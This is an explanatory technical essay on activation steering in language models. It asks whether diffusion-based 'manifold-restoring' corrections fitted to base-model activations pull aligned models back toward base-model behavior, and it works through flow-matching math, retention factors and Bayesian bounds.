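# Do manifold-restoring interventions pull aligned language models back toward base-model behavior?

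## Background: steering a language model and why strong edits damage its text

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing numbers inside the model while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Small edits can make a model's answers friendlier or turn them toward a chosen topic, but large edits tend to ruin the text. Newer methods repair large edits using a second, statistical model of what the first model's internal numbers normally look like. Researchers usually fit this statistical model to a base model, which has learned only to predict text. But the model they want to steer is often an aligned model, which has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Because of this mismatch, the repair might also move the aligned model back toward the base model's behavior.

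### Activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how the model generates each token. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text. A stack of layers then transforms each vector, mixing in information from other tokens. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule selects one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

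A token's activation is its vector at a given layer. Most steering work uses the vector in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies two Llama models, in which this vector holds 2,048 numbers for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger. An activation is therefore a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and steering moves that point.

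Steering is useful because some concepts correspond roughly to directions in the model's activation space. Braun thinks this is almost certainly not true of all concepts, but cites good evidence that it is true of some, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal.

### Base models and aligned models

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers build an AI assistant in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, code and forum threads continue, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is often called an aligned model in this literature, although post-training does not guarantee alignment.

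The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI illustrate the scale of training, because their developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by post-training. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then used preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

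The boundary between base and aligned models is not sharp. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the later part of base training. Marks and colleagues also note that a base model works as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue; one early prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations. We therefore have to specify the prompt before we can say what the base model would do.

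### Adding a vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced a very simple form of steering. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed an unrelated prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult. The steered model continued with a declaration of love. In symbols,

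h' = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is the coefficient that sets the strength of the edit, and h' is the steered activation.

One pair of words makes for a noisy vector, so a popular recipe takes averages. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect one set of prompts on which the model shows a behavior and another on which it does not. They record the activations at the same layer for both sets and subtract one average from the other:

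v = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it)

When one group contains harmful requests and the other harmless ones, the same subtraction gives the refusal direction, which matters for safety edits.

Suppose activations had only three numbers. Two friendly texts give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), with an average of (4, 1, 1). Two hostile texts give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), with an average of (1, 2, 1). The steering vector v is the friendly average minus the hostile average, or (3, −1, 0). Adding αv to a new activation h = (2, 2, 1) with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5, 1), which is close to the friendly average. With α = 10, the result is (32, −8, 1), which is far from all four recorded activations, whose numbers lie between 0 and 5.

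Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because the vectors differ in length. Turner and colleagues describe values below 15 as typical. Luo and colleagues set the size of the edit relative to the average length of an activation, and observe that the edit often has to be at least as long as the activation itself.

### Why large coefficients break the text

The damage can be repetition or excess length. When Luo and colleagues steered a model toward scientific testing methods, it got stuck repeating "the determination of the method for the determination of the method". In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making answers more compassionate lengthened them from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once the coefficient reached 4.

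Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the effects of steering across a range of strengths in two aligned models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They separated the model's preference for the target concept from its ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer. As the steering coefficient grew from zero, preference rose almost linearly at first, then flattened. Coherence was highest near zero and fell as the edit grew in either direction. Past a certain strength, then, more steering adds little of the target concept and makes the text much less coherent.

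The usual explanation is that the edit pushes the activation off-manifold. Normal activations concentrate in a small part of their space, the activation manifold, and training has fitted the later layers only to inputs from that part. Nothing in training determined what those layers should compute from a point like (32, −8, 1). Errors then compound during generation, because each bad token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes this as a drift away from natural activations that can build up over successive tokens, causing repetition and falling fluency.

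When the added vector is much larger than the original activation, activations from different contexts end up pointing in nearly the same direction, which may be why strong edits cause loops in particular. In the toy example, a second activation, (4, 1, 1), points about 30 degrees away from (2, 2, 1). After an edit with α = 10, the two become (34, −9, 1) and (32, −8, 1), less than one degree apart. The later layers then receive almost the same direction whatever the text was about, and the information that distinguishes one context from another becomes very hard to recover.

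"Off-manifold" is best understood as a claim about probability. Xu and colleagues write it as an assumption: for inputs x that the model handles stably,

Pr[ d(h(x), M) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here M is the manifold, d is the distance to it, and ε and δ are small numbers. Normal activations almost always lie within a short distance of M. A steered activation is off-manifold if it lies at a distance that normal activations almost never reach. Such an activation is improbable but not impossible, and the definition does not imply that the resulting text is bad.

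Vogels and colleagues turned the idea into a test. They compress the activations to a few dimensions and measure distance relative to how much normal activations vary in each direction. An activation counts as out of distribution if it is farther out than 95% of the normal ones. One normal activation in twenty fails the test by construction, so the edge of the "manifold" depends partly on the researcher's choice of cutoff.

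A correction also depends on which activations count as normal. Vogels and colleagues used activations from prompts that show the target behavior, while Luo and colleagues used activations from web documents. The activations used to fit a correction are called its reference distribution, and they depend on both the model and the texts it processes. An activation can be common in an aligned model during conversation but rare in a base model processing web pages.

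The best direct support for the off-manifold explanation of the damage comes from a small, tidy task. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations from one weekday to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, along either a curve fitted to normal activations or a straight line. The model's outputs stayed close to their usual pattern along the curve but moved far from it along the straight line. Because both routes had the same endpoints, the difference must come from the states in between.

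Evidence from open-ended text is less conclusive. Vogels and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, MERA, on Gemma-2-2B. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, MERA's text collapsed into gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) of 18.1, against 7.9 for their method. They attribute the collapse to MERA's larger average coefficient, 0.28 against 0.12. But MERA's average coefficient was almost the same on their two other open-ended tasks, 0.27 and 0.28, and its perplexity there was 6.1 and 3.9, so the coefficient cannot be the whole cause. Xu and colleagues fit their curves very closely, but they infer the loss of "validity" from the model's output scores and do not measure each activation's distance from the manifold.

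Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They argue that steering vectors carry unrelated content, such as an incidental topic or writing style, which degrades the text when injected. When they planted an irrelevant topic in the training data of a toy example, ordinary steering lost 46% of its effect, while steering with a filtered vector lost 12%. This experiment measured the loss of steering, not damage to the text, so it supports only part of their argument. Unrelated content and activations leaving the manifold could both degrade the text at the same time. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) is suitably cautious in saying that fluency falls "possibly" because activations leave the manifold.

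### The manifold is an idealization

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does to someone standing on it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this strict definition to language models and assumes that, at every layer, one smooth, connected surface contains all the activations that arise from text. There is evidence against this strong assumption at the model's input. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the vectors that four models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, assign to tokens before any layer has processed them. In all four models, the number of dimensions varied too much from place to place for the vectors to form a single manifold.

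Their tests did not cover activations in the middle layers, where most steering happens, so the strict version could still hold there. The case for correction depends little on the strict version, because the correction methods rely only on the weaker claim that normal activations are dense in some regions and sparse in others. "Manifold" is a convenient name for the dense part.

### Correction and Bayesian inference

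A correction step replaces a steered activation with a nearby one that is more typical of the reference distribution. Luo and colleagues built a prominent example, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model trained on one billion activations to model what normal ones look like. GLP corrects a steered activation by adding noise and then removing it.

They fitted one GLP to the base version of Llama 8B on web text, then used it to correct steering in the aligned version. This improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the steered trait. Because the GLP was fitted to the base model, the correction could also pull the aligned model toward base-model behavior.

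The word "prior" in the name comes from Bayesian inference, a rule for combining expectations with evidence. Suppose a friend writes, "I'm having lunch with Jame." She may have mistyped "Jane," or she may know someone called Jame. The prior is what the reader expects before seeing the spelling, say 999 to 1 in favor of Jane. The likelihood is how probable that spelling is under each possibility, perhaps 1% if she meant Jane and 99% if she meant Jame. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each name, then rescaling so the results sum to one, gives the posterior, which is about 91% for Jane. If the reader knows that the friend has a colleague called Jame, and so starts at 9 to 1 for Jane, the posterior is instead about 92% for Jame. In a correction step, the steered activation corresponds to the typed word, and the reference distribution supplies the prior. An unusual activation may be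 an error, or it may be what the person steering intended.

### What correction might do to an aligned model

The central question is whether correction moves an aligned model toward base-model behavior, meaning that its outputs are closer to the base model's outputs on the same prompt with correction than without it. The dialogue formatting must also be the same, because it changes a base model's behavior so much. The outputs compared can be next-token probabilities or some property of whole answers, such as how often the model refuses. Greater fluency or more of a steered trait does not count by itself. Luo and colleagues scored only those two things in their steering experiments, so their scores cannot answer the question.

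Broken text is far from anything the base model or the unsteered aligned model would normally write, so repairing it may bring the output closer to both. A fair test therefore has to measure the distance to each model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* already computes something close to the distance to the aligned model, by measuring how probable a steered answer is under that model without steering. The same calculation with the base model would give the other distance. If there is a pull toward the base model, the output would move closer to it by more than the repair of damaged text explains.

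Correction might also undo edits made for safety, such as steering a model to refuse dangerous requests more firmly. A correction step has no information about why an activation is unusual, so it may remove some of the added tendency to refuse while repairing the damage to the text.

It is also unclear whether correction rules out behavior that the base model never showed. Turner and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians but has never seen eloquent mathematics. They suggest that there may be no prompt that elicits it, while steering might activate both abilities at once. The resulting activation could be a new combination of familiar parts, or it could lie in a region that the reference distribution treats as noise.

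## How a generative model corrects a steered activation

GLP adds noise to a steered activation, which hides part of the edit. As GLP removes the noise, it fills in the hidden part with what is typical of the activations in its training data. The result therefore depends on how much noise GLP adds and on which activations it was trained on.

### Training the prior

To collect training data, Luo and colleagues ran Llama models on documents from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, and recorded one billion residual-stream activations. For Llama 8B, they recorded activations at layer 15, in the middle of the model, for every token except the start-of-document marker. The GLP they fitted to these activations has 3.4 billion parameters, over 40% as many as Llama 8B.

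GLP processes each token separately. It has no attention layers, which carry information between tokens in a language model, so it learns what single activations look like but not which ones tend to follow one another. Its only information about the surrounding text is what the activation itself contains.

The training method is flow matching, a form of diffusion in which a network learns to turn noise into data. The program first standardizes each real activation, so that every number in it has mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. It then draws random noise ε and a noise level t between 0 and 1, and blends the noise with the standardized activation z_0:

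z_t = (1 − t)z_0 + tε

The network receives the blend z_t and the level t. It has to predict the velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the blend moves as t rises:

u = ε − z_0

Suppose one number in z_0 is 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.5. The blend is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. Following that velocity backward from t = 0.5 to t = 0 gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, the original number. But the network receives only the 0.5. An original number of 1 with noise of 0 would give the same blend, with a velocity of −1.

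Training minimizes the squared error, so the network's best strategy is to predict the average velocity over all the cases that could have produced the blend, weighted by their probability. This optimal prediction is

û = (z_t − E[z_0 | z_t]) / t

where E[z_0 | z_t] is the average clean activation given the blend. In Bayesian terms, the training activations supply the prior and the noise supplies the likelihood. If 2 is common in the training data and 1 is rare, the network moves the blend toward 2.

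### The correction, line by line

The published pseudocode has five operations:

1. **Add the steering vector.** As before, h' = h + αv.
2. **Standardize.** Subtract the mean of each number and divide by its standard deviation, using the values from GLP's training data.
3. **Blend with noise.** At the published setting of t = 0.5, the blend is half steered activation and half noise.
4. **Denoise.** Ask the network for the velocity, move to a slightly lower noise level t', and repeat until t reaches 0. Each move is z_t' = z_t + û(t' − t).
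5. **Restore the scale.** Multiply by the standard deviations and add the means back. The language model's later layers continue from the result.

Luo and colleagues set the number of denoising steps to 20, but their pseudocode spaces 20 noise levels evenly between 0.5 and 0, which makes 19 moves from one level to the next. Only the starting noise is random, so the same steered activation can come out somewhat differently if the procedure is run again. Nineteen passes through a 3.4-billion-parameter network take roughly eight times as much computation as one token's pass through Llama 8B.

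### What the noise level controls

At noise level t, the ratio of activation to noise in the blend is (1 − t)/t, which is 9 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and about 0.11 at t = 0.9. When there is little noise, the network can change the activation only slightly, so the damage from steering remains. Adding a lot of noise removes the damage, but also most of the edit and most of the activation's information about the text. At t = 1, none of the input remains, and GLP generates a random activation like those web text produces.

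Luo and colleagues took this idea from image editing. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) started from a crude painting of colored strokes, added enough noise to hide the brush marks but not the layout, and used a diffusion model to fill in realistic detail. Adding more noise made the pictures more realistic but less faithful to the painting. Starting noise levels between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable paintings. An all-white image was harder because every realistic picture is far from it, so the user has to give up faithfulness to get realism. A very strong steering edit may pose a similar problem.

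The hope is that the denoiser will keep the concept added by steering and remove the damage. This is plausible for a concept that already accounts for much of the variation among normal activations, but less so for one that hardly varies among them, because the denoiser may remove an unusually large value along with the damage.

Choosing t is also harder than it is for pictures. Meng and colleagues suggest showing a user the result, asking whether it should be more realistic or more faithful, and adjusting the level based on the answer. No one can judge an activation by looking at it, so researchers have to rely on the text the model produces. The image range of 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't justify GLP's 0.5 either, because SDEdit scales its noise differently and adds fresh noise during denoising. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay,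 2026) applied GLP to a model of amino-acid sequences and used t = 0.7 for its main steering experiments. At that level, the blend contains less than half as much activation as noise.

### How well the prior fits its own data

Luo and colleagues generated 50,000 activations from pure noise and compared them with 50,000 real ones, taking one token per document. Their measure was the Fréchet distance, which reduces each set to its mean μ and its covariance Σ (how much each number varies, and how the numbers vary together). Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the formula, with r for the real set and g for the generated one:

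FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When each activation is a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A lower distance is better, but two samples of real activations differ by chance, so the distance between them serves as a floor.

| Activations | Floor | GLP | SAE reconstruction | GLP ÷ floor | SAE ÷ floor |
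|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 1B (largest GLP) | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 | 2.4 | 9.0 |

GLP did better than the sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although the comparison favored the SAEs because they reconstruct a real activation given as input, while GLP starts from noise alone. The margin is modest on Llama 8B, the model that matters for steering an aligned assistant. The ratios to the floor, which Hinjos and Urcelay use to compare models of different width, are only a guide. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) warns that finite-sample error can differ between generators and even reverse their ranking.

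Luo and colleagues' description of the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones fits their plots, which show only the two directions of greatest variation. But Llama 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the Fréchet distance is more than twice the floor. They also measured that distance with 1,000 denoising steps, while the correction uses 20. Hinjos and Urcelay found that with few steps the distance mostly reflects errors in the denoising procedure. The correction starts at t = 0.5, however, so its 20 steps cover only half the path from noise to data, which may reduce these errors.

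In a test closer to actual use, Luo and colleagues applied the correction to unedited activations. They replaced the base model's activations on held-out web text with versions that GLP had blended with noise and denoised (t = 0.5, 20 steps). The model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when an SAE reconstructed the activations. So on familiar material, the correction preserves most of the information the model needs to predict the next token.

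Hinjos and Urcelay checked whether correction makes a steered activation more typical by measuring GLP's prediction error, which is higher for unusual activations. In the protein model, the error was 0.87 without steering, 1.74 after the strongest edit and 0.94 after correction. But GLP also made the correction, so this test cannot detect anything GLP has learned wrongly.

### What the Fréchet distance can miss

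Two very different sets of points can have the same mean and covariance, which makes the Fréchet distance between them 0. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two sets of points drawn as visibly different pentagons. The paper also compares 10,000 real photographs, less than 1% of the ImageNet training set, with the whole set. The distance was 4.13, which would normally count as very strong performance for an image generator. A low distance therefore does not show that a generator covers everything in the data.

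The Fréchet distance can miss the absence of rare states, which is its most serious gap. Suppose that along one direction 999 activations in 1,000 scatter around 0, the other scatters around 10, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A generator that never produces the rare group has a Fréchet distance of about 0.0025. A generator that produces both groups but spreads the common one 10% too widely does worse, at about 0.009. The first generator could reach exactly 0 by shifting the common group by 0.01 and widening it by about 5%.

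The test sample may also miss rare states. If a state occurs once in a million tokens, GLP's billion training tokens contain about a thousand examples of it, but a test sample of 50,000 has a 95% chance of containing none. The test would then not show whether GLP had learned the state. Earlier work on images gives some reason to expect that it had not. According to *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026), that work found that diffusion models tend to under-represent sparse regions of their data.

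A single number also doesn't show where the error lies. Lee and Kim found that one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance between generated and real images. GLP's 5.93 could be spread over thousands of directions or concentrated in a few. If the refusal direction were one of those few, the error could have a large effect on a safety edit.

### Two mismatches with an aligned model

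All these distances compare GLP with the base model's activations on web text. Activations from an aligned model in conversation come from both a different model and a different kind of text, and either difference can occur without the other.

| | Web pages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | GLP's training data | Text mismatch only |
| **Aligned model** | Model mismatch only | Both mismatches |

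The model mismatch comes from post-training, which changes the network's weights, so the base and aligned models can produce different activations at layer 15 for the same web page. The text mismatch comes from differences between conversations and web pages. Conversations contain turn markers, direct requests and an assistant's replies, which are much rarer on web pages, so the same model will produce different activations for the two kinds of text.

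Fitting GLP to the aligned model's activations on web pages would remove the model mismatch, and fitting it to the base model's activations on conversations would remove the text mismatch. Strictly speaking, only the model mismatch pulls activations toward the base model. The text mismatch pulls them toward states typical of web pages, and could do so even if GLP were fitted entirely to the aligned model. The two could be hard to tell apart from the output, since either might make an assistant sound less like an assistant. Luo and colleagues' transfer test swapped in the aligned model but kept the web text, so it bears only on the model mismatch.

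More training would not close either gap. In experiments on Llama 1B, each 60-fold increase in computation halved the distance between GLP's loss and its estimated minimum. But a GLP at that minimum would still describe the base model's activations on web pages, only more accurately.

### A prior without context or purpose

GLP is also unconditional. Its denoiser receives only the blended activation and the noise level, not the prompt, the activation from before the edit, or the steering vector. How much of an edit survives therefore depends on the training data near the blended activation, not on what the edit was for.

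The same limitation applies to context. An activation typical of recipes counts as normal even in a legal argument, so a correction can produce an activation that is common in general but wrong for the sentence. More noise makes this more likely because it also hides the activation's information about the sentence. Luo and colleagues suggest giving the denoiser the clean activation as an extra input, and *UniSteer* (2026) guides a similar model with text.

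An unconditional correction can shift a model's output even when there is no edit to correct. Hinjos and Urcelay hid a tenth of a protein's amino acids and let the model fill them in, repeating this for 30 rounds without steering. Without correction, water-repelling and water-attracting proteins both moved toward the middle. With correction, both groups became more water-repelling. The correction added about 0.8 to the hydrophobicity score in each group, nearly twice the standard deviation among natural proteins. It shifted electric charge by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

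The GLP in this experiment was trained on the same model it corrected, so a model mismatch cannot explain the shift. Something like a text mismatch might explain it, because the GLP was trained on intact sequences but the correction was applied at hidden positions. The experiment also used thirty rounds at t = 0.7, a much stronger correction than one pass at t = 0.5, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to what to expect in a chat model.

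## The case that correction pulls a model toward base behavior

GLP cannot distinguish between an edit, damage, and what the aligned model would have produced anyway. It should therefore shrink or remove states that are normal for an assistant but rare in the reference data, along with the damage. With Bayesian inference, this argument can be used to estimate how much of an edit survives at a given noise level.

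### The steered activation as a noisy measurement

An inverse problem is the task of recovering something unknown from an incomplete or noisy measurement of it, such as a sharp photograph from a blurred one. GLP's correction has the same form. Let z' be the steered activation after standardization. Dividing GLP's blend, (1 − t)z' + tε, by 1 − t changes only the scale and gives

y = z' + σε, where σ = t/(1 − t)

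The denoiser therefore works from y, a measurement of the steered activation with noise of standard deviation σ. The value of σ is 0.25 at t = 0.2, 1 at t = 0.5 and 2.3 at t = 0.7. At the published setting of t = 0.5, the noise is as large as the normal variation of each standardized number.

The denoiser has to get from y to a clean activation x. For a normal activation plus noise, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate:

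p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The prior p(x) is large for activations that are common in the reference data, and the other factor, the likelihood, is large for activations close to y. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove that a diffusion model with a random denoising process draws its output from a distribution of this form. Their version is centered on the edited input because they do not add noise to it first.

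Denoising has been studied as a defense against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to make a classifier mislabel it. It tends to replace the altered image with a more ordinary one nearby, which removes the perturbation. A steering edit also deliberately makes an input improbable in order to alter a network's output, and the denoising formula does not distinguish it from an attack. The analogy is imperfect because attackers keep their changes small, while steering edits are often as large in norm as the activation.

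For steering, the formula also wrongly assumes that y is just a normal activation plus noise. Because y also contains a steering vector, the formula can't give the probability that a particular x is what the person steering wanted. Meng and colleagues make a similar point about SDEdit. They don't know how a user's painting relates to the real image the user has in mind, so the standard methods for inverse problems don't apply. The formula does describe how a perfectly trained denoiser would process y, whatever y contains. GLP only approximates that denoiser, and the approximation is probably worse for strong edits because GLP's training data contained few or no blends like them.

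### How much of an edit survives

Consider a single direction in activation space, and suppose the reference activations follow a bell curve along it with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Blending them with noise gives values with variance

V(t) = (1 − t)²s² + t²

For this prior, the best prediction of the velocity is proportional to the blend:

û = (t − (1 − t)s²) · z_t / V(t)

The expression in brackets is half the rate at which V changes with t. Following the velocity therefore rescales the blend in proportion to √V. At t = 0, V is s², so denoising multiplies the blend by s/√V(t). The blend contained the edit multiplied by 1 − t, so the fraction of the edit that remains, the retention factor, is

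r = (1 − t)s / √((1 − t)²s² + t²)

Wang and Vastola (2024) derive the same result in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, using a different notation in which r = √(s² / (s² + σ²)). *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) solves the equation for flow matching, where time runs in the opposite direction.

| Standard deviation s in the reference data | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
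|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

At t = 0.5, an edit along a direction that varies a lot in web text keeps almost all of its size, while an edit along a direction that hardly varies keeps only a tenth. Lowering t to 0.2 raises the smallest fraction kept from 0.10 to 0.37, but also leaves more of the damage in place. GLP follows the velocity in 19 discrete steps rather than continuously, which changes these fractions slightly. For s = 0.1 at t = 0.5, the fraction kept is 0.09.

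Standardization gives each of Llama 8B's 4,096 numbers a variance of 1, but a direction that combines many of them can still have a much larger or smaller variance. The variances along any full set of perpendicular directions must average 1, so high variance along some directions means lower variance along the others. If 400 directions had s = 3, for instance, the other 3,696 would have an average variance of only 0.13. An edit along a direction with that variance would keep about a third of its size at t = 0.5.

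GLP's sampler removes less of an edit than exact Bayesian inference would. It adds noise once, then follows a fixed path, and on average keeps a fraction r of the edit, while a sampler that draws from the posterior keeps only r². At t = 0.5, GLP's sampler keeps 0.71 of the edit along a direction with s = 1 and 0.10 along one with s = 0.1, compared with 0.50 and 0.01 for posterior sampling. Both samplers replace what they remove with random variation typical of the reference data. A normal activation therefore still looks normal after correction, but along a direction with s = 0.1 its new value is almost unrelated to its old one.

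Real activations do not follow a single bell curve, so the formula is a simplification, but there is some evidence that it is useful. Wang and Vastola found that, at moderate and high noise levels, trained image models denoise almost as if their data followed a bell curve with the same mean and covariance. Using the formula, they skipped the first 15–30% of the sampling steps and still produced high-quality images. At low noise levels, a mixture of several bell curves described the models better. Applying the formula to a diffusion model of activations at t = 0.5 means assuming that the same holds for such a model and that t = 0.5 counts as moderate noise for it.

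### Correction without an edit

Nothing in this derivation depends on steering having caused the deviation. The same shrinkage applies to whatever the aligned model produces by itself.

Suppose post-training has shifted the model's average activation along some direction to 2, while the base model's activations on web text average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. At t = 0.5 the retention factor is 0.29. Even if nobody has edited the activations, correction moves the aligned model's average to about 0.57, which removes more than 70% of the difference between the two models along that direction.

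Suppose someone steers the model to strengthen this trait by adding 1. The activation rises from 2 to 3, and correction then reduces it to 0.86. The trait ends up weaker than in the aligned model with no steering and no correction. Steering still raises the value above the 0.57 that correction alone produces, so a researcher who compared only those two conditions would conclude that steering worked and miss the drop from 2.

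This example is the clearest form of the argument, but its numbers are invented. It assumes that post-training shifts activations along directions that vary little in the reference data. That is plausible for habits specific to assistants, but less so for traits such as cheerfulness, which vary widely across web pages. The argument also requires that the shift come from the model mismatch and not the text mismatch. Correcting a text mismatch would pull the aligned model toward web text instead of base-model behavior.

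Image purification similarly degrades unedited inputs. *ADBM* (2024) reports that adding more noise before denoising steadily increased a classifier's resistance to adversarial images and steadily reduced its accuracy on clean ones. This confirms that stronger correction removes useful information from normal inputs, though the drop in accuracy doesn't show what replaced it.

### When aligned states form a separate group

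A single bell curve describes a base model's states poorly if assistant-like states form their own small cluster. Some web pages contain dialogues in which an expert answers questions or politely declines, so a base model may occasionally enter states like an assistant's. How often it does would have to be measured.

Suppose the prior has two modes, or clusters. The base mode contains 99.9% of the reference activations and the aligned mode 0.1%. The modes are D units apart, and both have a standard deviation of s = 0.5. A steering edit moves an activation exactly to the center of the aligned mode. If the added noise happens to be zero along the line between the modes, the posterior odds that the activation belongs to the aligned mode are

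(0.001 / 0.999) · exp( D² / 2(s² + σ²) )

The left-hand factor is the prior odds, which are 999 to 1 against the aligned mode. The exponential is the evidence in its favor, which grows with the distance between the modes and falls as GLP adds more noise. Nonzero noise is equally likely to raise or lower the odds, so a sampler that draws from the posterior keeps the edit more often than not only if

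D > √( 2(s² + σ²) · ln 999 )

At t = 0.5, s² + σ² is 1.25 and the modes have to be more than about 4.2 units apart. At t = 0.2, it is 0.31 and they have to be more than about 2.1 units apart. For modes 3 units apart, lowering the noise level from t = 0.5 to t = 0.2 is enough to raise the chance of keeping the same edit, averaged over the noise, from 13% to 99%.

With two modes, correction no longer shrinks every edit by the same fraction. If the activation stays in the aligned mode, correction preserves almost all of the edit. If the edit overshot that mode, correction brings the activation back toward the aligned center, which is what someone steering the model would want. If correction moves the activation to the base mode, the result is normal for that mode and contains no signal that later layers could use to detect what was lost.

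Once GLP has added the initial noise, its deterministic sampler gives a fixed outcome, whereas posterior sampling could send the same blend to either mode. *Unified Continuous Generative Models* (2025) gives an exact formula for the velocity when the prior is any mixture of bell curves. Along a single line, paths following this velocity cannot cross, so the blended values keep their order. The top 0.1% of normal blends become the top 0.1% of clean activations, which make up the aligned mode. The threshold falls from 4.2 to about 3.7 at t = 0.5, and from 2.1 to about 2.0 at t = 0.2. The deterministic sampler is again a little gentler, but it still undoes edits that lie too close to the base mode.

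The example also shows a limit on the pull: the rarity of the aligned mode has only a weak effect, because it enters through a logarithm. If the aligned mode contained one activation in a million instead of one in a thousand, the threshold for exact sampling at t = 0.5 would rise only from 4.2 to 5.9. Xiao and colleagues derive a more general rule of the same form, in which the logarithm of the ratio between two states' densities is weighed against the squared distance between them.

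Distances also add up over many dimensions. If the two modes differed by only 0.1 in each of the 4,096 numbers, they would be 6.4 units apart, well beyond the threshold. So a rare state may easily survive correction if it differs from common ones slightly in many dimensions. Correction is most likely to undo edits that move the activation a short distance, toward a state that is rare in the reference data and close to a common one.

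### Bounds on the effect of a wrong prior

Published theorems limit how far a correction can move its input and how much a change in the prior can alter the result. Meng and colleagues bound the distance between SDEdit's input and its output. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x − z'‖² ≤ σ² ( Cσ² + d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where d is the number of dimensions and C is an upper limit on the squared length of the score, the gradient of the log-probability that guides denoising. The bound increases with σ, in line with the trade-off between realism and faithfulness.

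For Llama 8B's activations, the bound is too loose to rule out large changes. With d = 4,096, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it allows a movement of 66 units even if C is zero. A typical standardized activation is only 64 units long, so the bound would permit GLP to replace the activation completely. At t = 0.2, the limit falls to about 16 units. The theorem also applies to a sampler that adds fresh noise during sampling, and it does not constrain the direction of movement, so it cannot establish a pull toward the base model.

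To study direction, we need to compare what happens to the same measurement under two different priors. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves a bound of this kind using total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(posterior 1, posterior 2) ≤ (2/Z) · TV(prior 1, prior 2)

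Z is the evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over prior 1, with the likelihood scaled to be at most 1. A small enough error in the prior therefore causes only a small error in the posterior. But when the measurement would be surprising under the prior, as a strongly steered activation would be, Z is tiny and the bound allows a large error.

In the two-mode example at the 4.2-unit threshold, Z is about 0.0018, so the multiplier 2/Z is about 1,100. Raising the aligned mode's weight from 0.001 to 0.002 changes the prior by only 0.001 in total variation, but it raises the probability of keeping the edit from 50% to 67% for a measurement at the center of the aligned mode. A GLP could therefore match its training data closely overall and still give the wrong probability of keeping a particular edit.

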